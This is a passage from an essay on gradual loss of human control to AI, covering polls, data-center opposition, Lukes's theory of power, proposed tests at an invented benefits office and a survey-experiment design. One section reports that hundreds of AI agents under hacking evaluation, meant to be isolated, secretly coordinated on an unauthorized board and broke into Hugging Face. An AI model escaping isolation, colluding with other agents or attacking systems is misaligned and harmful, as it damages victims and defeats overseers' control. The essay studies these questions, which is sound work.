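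The invented benefits office also had one such date, the day the council voted to buy the system. A resident could have asked at that meeting who would check the drafts in five years. But nobody had yet received a wrong letter, so she would have been objecting to a harm that might never happen. By the time wrong letters arrived, no vote would be coming up unless the city had to renew its contract with the vendor.

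### What the attack on Hugging Face changed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking abilities broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The evaluation organization METR later reported that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged messages on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to pace themselves in developing their most advanced systems, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed.

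These agents did roughly what people picture when they fear losing control of AI, and the public seems to have paid attention. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that September, 69 percent said they had followed the calls for a slowdown. Yet the share with a negative view of AI was 39 percent, compared with 36 percent a month earlier, a difference within the margin of error. If each poll had a margin of 3 points, the true change could have been anywhere from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 7, so a small shift is quite possible but a large one is unlikely.

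The two polls may also have missed the main effect. This question couldn't capture stronger dislike among people who already disliked AI in August, and some people may have changed their minds in July, when the news came out. But Quinnipiac's question about whether AI does more harm than good got almost the same answers in March and September, so a large change in July seems unlikely too.

The attack can't explain much of the opposition to data centers. Annenberg finished its second survey on July 19, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack and a day before OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. Nearly all of the 12-point rise must have come before the disclosure.

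Electricity bills provoked more opposition than a break-in by hundreds of AI agents. Few people outside Hugging Face had any reason to feel that the break-in had happened to them. Nobody had to leave home, whereas families near Three Mile Island did. An Ohio resident alarmed by the news had no hearing to attend, and no local official could have told OpenAI to stop. Walsh's idea predicts this fairly well if "imposed" matters as much as "suddenly", because the attack was sudden but was imposed on very few people.

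This makes it less certain that a sudden loss of control would alert the public, at least if the damage were small or far away. People might still react to a disaster that hurt them. It may also be too early to judge, since the data center campaigns took a year or more to grow from a little-known issue to 41 ballot measures.

### A substitute target or a practical hold

Some people think data centers stand in for AI itself. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centers represent "a fear and an angst" about being replaced by AI, losing one's livelihood, and energy prices. Nazzaro and Frazin add that data centers are among the few tangible signs of AI development. On this view, people who fear AI but can't do anything about it oppose the nearest part of it they can see. They might then argue about noise levels for years without saying that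 they worry about losing control of AI.

A more hopeful view is that people have found a practical way to influence AI development. A company that wants to train larger models needs more computers, which need land, power and often water, and local governments have a say over all of these. An ordinary resident may be able to vote on a zoning change, even though she has no vote on when OpenAI releases a model.

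Both views assume that the opponents object to AI, but the evidence on motives suggests that most of them object to the data center itself. If someone objects to a higher electricity bill because they don't want to pay more, that objection isn't a substitute for another one. Developers may end up testing this if they pay for their own power, cool their computers without city water and keep them quiet. Opponents who then drop their objections were worried about local effects, and those who still object must have some other reason, which may be AI.

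Opposition to data centers can restrain AI development whatever its motive, because a data center canceled only to save a town's water still can't be used to train models. It could also affect a large share of the industry. Free Press Journal cites an estimate that Texas accounts for about a quarter of the data center capacity due to open in the United States by 2030. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) warned in August that losses for candidates who favored data centers could lead to more moratoriums and threaten investment in AI.

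But analysts also told reporters that projects might move to other states, and that slower construction doesn't necessarily mean weaker demand for AI computing. Slower construction would also do little about the AI that offices already use. Even in a city that had just banned data centers, the benefits office could keep sending out unchecked decisions from computers elsewhere, and people there might not see a contradiction.

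The campaigns might still help people recognize a wider loss of influence. Carmita Wood and the other women at Cornell found the term "sexual harassment" after they compared their experiences, and residents who meet to fight a data center can do the same with theirs. Someone who came because she was worried about her water bill might learn that officials negotiated in secret, and start asking what else they had decided without her. The exit polls and the Annenberg surveys didn't measure whether this happens.

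The motives matter most when a developer offers a town something in return. CBS News found earlier in 2026 that more people thought a data center would help local tax revenue than thought it would hurt. A town that blocked a data center to protect its water supply and electricity prices has little reason to keep blocking it once the developer guarantees to protect both and offers to pay for a new school.

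## Could people accept the loss knowingly, and how could one tell?

People might knowingly hand decisions to AI, the way an aging father signs his finances over to his daughter because she is better with money. But silence alone doesn't show whether people have accepted a loss, failed to notice it, or resent it but see no point in objecting.

### Would people let it happen?

The forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is a detailed critique of Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, although its author calls it rough notes. The critic accepts that people may stop earning wages but points out that some would still own companies and other capital, which AI could invest for them. If AI systems earned wages, governments could take more than half in tax. Economic power would then be concentrated among a few people rather than lost to humans entirely.

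The critic makes a similar argument about politics. The few dozen people who run the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments would have selfish reasons not to compete so fiercely that they all lost control, and truthful AI advisers could warn them in time. The critic guesses that if researchers solve the technical problem of alignment (making AI do what people intend), everyone losing power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

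The critic also thinks a gradual decline would give people time to study it and respond better than they could today. The evidence on slow change only partly supports this. More time helps if someone notices the change or keeps a record of it. The residents of Freetown learned what had changed over decades of living beside the plants, but Twitter users stopped remarking on unusual cold after about five years.

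Kulveit replied in the comments that people can keep formal power after losing real power. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but he has little say in how it does so or where the money goes. AI might likewise earn income in the name of human owners who no longer control it. Another commenter objected that English kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I defied Parliament and was executed, James II lost his throne, and later kings gave up their remaining power with less resistance after seeing the French Revolution. The kings who fought Parliament had clearly noticed that they were losing power, so the example is poor evidence that the powerful would fail to notice. It does show that noticing may not be enough to keep power.

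One of Kulveit's co-authors described how leaders might accept the loss knowingly. A leader who fully understood the terms could take a deal that made him rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which his AI would take over and do as it pleased. If his rivals took such deals, he would be under pressure to take one too.

The co-author also complained that the critique treats the economy, culture and politics separately, when losses in one can cause losses in the others. An economist may count on the state to share out the income from AI, while a political scientist counts on voters to make the state do it, so each relies on a safeguard outside their own field. The critic replied that since all three start out healthy, they could just as well keep one another healthy. Neither side has evidence that settles this.

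Much of the dispute is about whether the few dozen most powerful people would lose control too. That question matters less to the 8 in 10 Americans who want AI kept under human control, because the critic agrees that nearly everyone outside those few dozen could lose influence. The people best able to recognize and resist the loss may also benefit when everyone else loses influence.

The critic also wrote out the best case for the other side, in which people come to prefer AI that flatters them over AI that warns them, and take warnings as attacks on their status. The critic found this case more convincing than expected, but still thought a change on that scale was unlikely. A finding by Sharma and colleagues resembles this scenario on a small scale. Users gave above-average ratings to conversations that could leave them disempowered.

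### When handing over a decision isn't a loss

The critic thinks Kulveit and colleagues assume too readily that leaving decisions to AI is bad. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and a well-aligned system might make better decisions for them. Insisting on human judgment could then be like letting a ten-year-old make the important choices. Chin and colleagues define control as reliably achieving one's goals, and by that definition people could even gain control by leaving more decisions to AI.

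In the comments to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit answers that this depends on whom the AI is aligned to. If a government's AI serves the government as an institution, officials may end up approving whatever it proposes. If it serves the president personally, the country moves toward dictatorship. The same question arises in the invented benefits office, where the AI system could serve the council, which wants to save money, the vendor, which wants a new contract, or the claimants. All of them might be happy with it for some years.

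A claimant who gets the right decision has achieved her goal this year. To have control in Chin and colleagues' sense, she and her neighbors must also be able to achieve goals they may have later, such as changing the rules for people who care for a sick parent. If the office couldn't make that change, they would have good decisions without control. They might still reasonably prefer that to controlling an office that refuses people by mistake.

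### Power that keeps complaints from forming

Political scientists have long argued about what to conclude when people with little power don't complain. Lukes (2005), in *Power*, describes three views. Robert Dahl studied open disputes in New Haven in the 1950s and counted who won. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that the powerful can also keep other people's grievances from reaching a vote. Lukes added a third view, in which power shapes what people notice and want so that they have no grievance to begin with. They may see their situation as natural, believe it is good for them, or be unable to imagine an alternative.

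This can happen without anyone intending it. Lukes argues that a company can exercise power through inaction, and without knowing the effects, provided it could have found them out. On his account, a drug company exercises such power if it sells a dangerous medicine without checking whether it is safe, but tobacco companies did not before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful. By that standard, a vendor that never checked whether its system made officials careless would have power over claimants even if it meant well.

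Lukes's main example is Matthew Crenson's 1971 study of two neighboring steel cities in Indiana. The cities were equally polluted and had similar populations, but East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949 and Gary waited until 1962. Several steel companies operated in East Chicago, whereas US Steel had built Gary and dominated it. The company hardly had to do anything, because people expected it to object. One campaigner recalled that its executives would agree that the pollution was terrible "and pat you on the head."

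The comparison is useful because East Chicago suggests what Gary might have done without one dominant company. But the campaigners in Gary had a grievance, so the study is better evidence that power kept an issue out of politics than that it kept people from minding the pollution. Lukes also has to assume that clean air wouldn't have reduced jobs in the city. If it would have meant fewer jobs, some residents may have understood the choice and preferred the jobs.

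John Gaventa tested the third dimension more directly in a poor mining valley in Kentucky and Tennessee, where outside companies owned much of the land. He wanted to know why such glaring inequality hadn't led to a revolt. *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley* (Gaventa, 2018) summarizes the answer from his 1980 book. Over time, the companies' control of land and minerals had let some issues and voices into politics and kept others out. At the extreme, that control could lead people to accept an unjust situation and even defend it.

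James Scott thought Gaventa might have missed resistance that people were hiding from him. The peasants and slaves Scott studied praised their masters in public and mocked them in private. In one of his examples, an Ethiopian peasant bows deeply to a great lord and silently farts. A clerk in the benefits office might similarly praise the AI system in the staff survey, then redo its calculations by hand after her manager goes home.

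Gaventa calls this one of the most useful critiques of his book. Since he first went to the valley, residents there and in similar places have built strong organizations to fight destructive mining and unequal taxes. Two of the largest grew out of research that documented who owned the land. So people had not permanently accepted their situation, but we can't tell from this what they had thought earlier. The research may have shown them an injustice they hadn't seen, or given them the evidence and allies to fight one they had always resented.

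The valley is also an easier case than AI in one respect, because Gaventa could see the inequality he expected people to object to. A researcher would have more trouble showing that there was anything to object to in an office that sends out letters quickly and gets most of them right.

### Who decides what people's interests are?

A researcher who says that a contented person has a grievance is claiming to know that person's interests better than they do. The political scientist Colin Hay found this condescending, since it treats ordinary people as dupes and puts the academic above them. Nelson Polsby similarly objected that outsiders shouldn't decide which issues a community ought to care about. The researcher's view can also become impossible to refute, because someone convinced that everyone needs a human to decide their case can dismiss every satisfied claimant as deceived.

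But contentment isn't always good evidence either. Lukes cites a survey from 1944, the year after a famine in Bengal. Women there had worse health and nutrition than men, yet only 2.5 percent of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 48.5 percent of widowers. In this case, a doctor could have checked whether the widows' answers were accurate.

Lukes proposes letting the people concerned decide, under conditions in which the powerful can't influence their choice. Researchers can also look at what people do when they get a way out. In India, many Untouchables converted to Islam, Christianity or Buddhism, which promised equality, and in 1956 a large number became Buddhists together. These conversions are hard to explain if Untouchables had simply accepted their place in the caste system, even though it seemed to rest on the agreement of everyone in it, including those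 at the bottom.

Ted Benton, an early critic of Lukes, replied that the researcher still chooses which conditions count as free. Even if one company stops influencing people, someone else may start. Lukes concedes that the evidence will never be conclusive. AI makes the problem harder because people may rely on AI for the information they use to judge it.

Still, researchers can largely study whether people recognize the loss without deciding what anyone's real interests are. For example, a claimant may believe that an official checked her income when he only signed the letter, and she is wrong about that whatever she wants. Once she knows what happened, she can decide for herself whether she minds.

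### Four tests at the benefits office

*Can people take the decisions back?* The city could switch off the AI system for a month and see whether the office still works. The office decides 10,000 cases a year, or about 830 a month. If four officials still know how to decide cases without a draft, and each can decide 100 a month, they would get through 400. That is less than half, so the council's legal right to cancel the contract would be of little use that month. Failing the test wouldn't prove that people hadn't consented, since people can knowingly agree to something they can't undo, such as selling a house. But to have consented knowingly, the council would need to have understood that the handover was final.

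*Do people still approve of the system when they are fully informed?* In the mixed case, the office sends out fewer wrong decisions than before, but officials now miss most of the errors in the drafts. Researchers could tell this to a random half of a sample of residents, give the other half a neutral text of the same length, and ask both whether they approve of the system. If approval were much lower in the informed half, it would suggest that many residents had probably misunderstood the system they approved of. If approval were about the same in both halves, the city would have some evidence that residents accept the loss knowingly.

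The result would depend on who wrote the information and whether it was true. *Power, quiescence, and pollution* describes Blackwell, Oklahoma, where a closed zinc smelter had left lead and other metals behind. Residents heard in the mid-1990s that the cleanup had succeeded. They learned in 2006 that the site was still polluting their town, so their silence in the years between should not be counted as consent.

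*Do people regret it later?* Some chatbot users regretted messages that AI had written for them, and a claimant could regret supporting the new system if it wrongly refused her. But one wrong refusal wouldn't show that she had chosen badly, because the old system also made mistakes. William Connolly, whom Lukes cites, suggested asking which of two policies a person would choose after experiencing the results of both. Officials could work for three months with the drafts and three months without them, then say which they preferred. A lack of regret would tell us less, because people may not regret the change if their wishes changed along with the system or if they never learned that a refusal was a mistake.

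Independent reviewers could test whether the office still changes its decisions when people object. They could find 100 wrong refusals and 100 correct ones and help all 200 claimants appeal. If the office reversed 90 of the wrong refusals and 5 of the correct ones, objecting would clearly make a difference. If it reversed 10 of each, an appeal's success would not depend on whether the refusal was wrong. The reviewers should then check whether the same mistakes appear in new letters, since an office can correct individual cases without fixing the system. They should also ignore how sympathetic its replies are, because US Steel's executives were sympathetic too, and an AI system can send a kind answer to every complaint.

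The tests on taking decisions back and changing course measure whether people still have control, while those on informed approval and regret measure whether people accept what has happened. The table shows that a city needs both kinds.

| What residents know and think | The city can still take the decisions back | The city can't take them back |
|---|---|---|
| They understand the arrangement and approve | Ordinary delegation | A loss accepted knowingly |
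| They understand it and object | A dispute that voters can settle | A loss recognized but not stopped |
| They don't understand it, and would object if they did | An unnoticed change that the city can still reverse | A loss that people failed to recognize |

### Why adoption rates aren't enough

Counting how many people and offices use AI would be much easier, but *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that such counts usually don't distinguish uses that give people more control from uses that give them less. A programmer who has AI write all her code, for example, may be building things she couldn't build before. A commenter on the post compared this to a piano, which lets a composer do far more than she could with her voice alone.

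In the benefits office, AI drafts every decision from the first year on, so the adoption rate stays at 100 percent whether the officials keep checking carefully or almost stop. A low rate can also mislead. If a city used AI only to decide which complaints an official would read, that one use could matter more than a hundred clerks using it to fix their spelling. Adoption does show where a loss is possible, since an office that neither uses AI nor depends on anyone else's can't have lost control to it.

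The same post proposes several better measures. One is to ask people whether they feel disempowered, but the widows in Bengal show how badly that can fail. Another is to test whether people can predict what a system will do. Researchers could ask the claimant, for example, whether a new pay slip would change her result. They could also adapt formal definitions of power from computer science, which roughly measure how well someone could achieve a wide range of goals from their current position. The post warns that a remote control for the whole universe would not give you much power if nobody told you what the buttons did.

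The most practical proposal is to test the overseers by sending them mistakes they ought to catch. Suppose that in the fifth year the city slipped 50 drafts with known errors into the officials' files, and removed them before any letters went out. Officials who still caught 80 percent of errors, as in the first year, would find about 40, while officials who now caught only 4 percent would find about two. A commenter on *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* adds that such tests mostly detect the kinds of failure their designers expect. The tests also miss cases in which an official sees an error but the institution is slow to respond or unwilling to admit liability.

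### A proposed experiment

None of these measures shows whether people are less likely to recognize a loss of control when it happens in steps. Clayton's and Yeung's experiments on democracy didn't compare gradual with sudden change either. Nobody has yet run the survey experiment proposed below.

Researchers would recruit 2,000 adults and randomly split them into two equal groups. Everyone would read about five years in a benefits office that uses AI. At the start, officials read every draft and decide every appeal. At the end, they sign all the letters unread, the AI system handles the appeals, and nobody left in the office can decide a case without it. One group would read that all this happened in the fifth year, after four uneventful ones, while the other would read about one small change each year. Both texts would be the same length and end with the same paragraph.

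Participants would first say in their own words what, if anything, had changed. They would then answer yes or no to the question "Have people lost control over who gets housing support?" Last, they would say whether they would accept this arrangement in their own city. Anyone who said control was lost but would still accept the arrangement would be accepting the loss knowingly, at least hypothetically.

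If about half of each group says that control was lost, the standard error of the difference between the groups is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0224

or 2.24 percentage points. Researchers usually accept a 5 percent risk of finding a difference where none exists, which requires a result at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80 percent chance of getting such a result, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

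(1.96 + 0.84) × 2.24 ≈ 6.3 points

The experiment could therefore detect a difference of about 6 points, such as 53 percent in one group and 47 in the other. If the true difference were only 3 points, the researchers would have about a 27 percent chance of detecting it, and they would need about 4,400 people in each group to raise that chance to 80 percent.

The researchers should also add a third group of 1,000 that reads about a harmless change, such as a new filing system. Clayton's study included a similar group, and many people in it saw a threat too. Without this baseline, the researchers could compare sudden with gradual change but couldn't tell how many people in either group had really recognized a loss.

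A written story like this, called a vignette, also leaves out much of what makes slow change hard to see. Participants would read about every step in one sitting, as Yeung's did. They wouldn't have received a fast, polite letter from the office or taken a job there after the change. The yes-or-no question would also suggest to them that control might have been lost, so the open question has to come first.

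If fewer people recognized the loss when it came in steps, even with all the steps on one page, they would probably miss more of it over five real years. If both groups recognized it equally often, we would know only that people can recognize a gradual loss when someone else has picked out the relevant changes and put them in order. People also can't reliably say what they would accept in a city they have only read about. To find that out, researchers would have to ask residents of a real city the same questions every year, starting before the city switched the system on.
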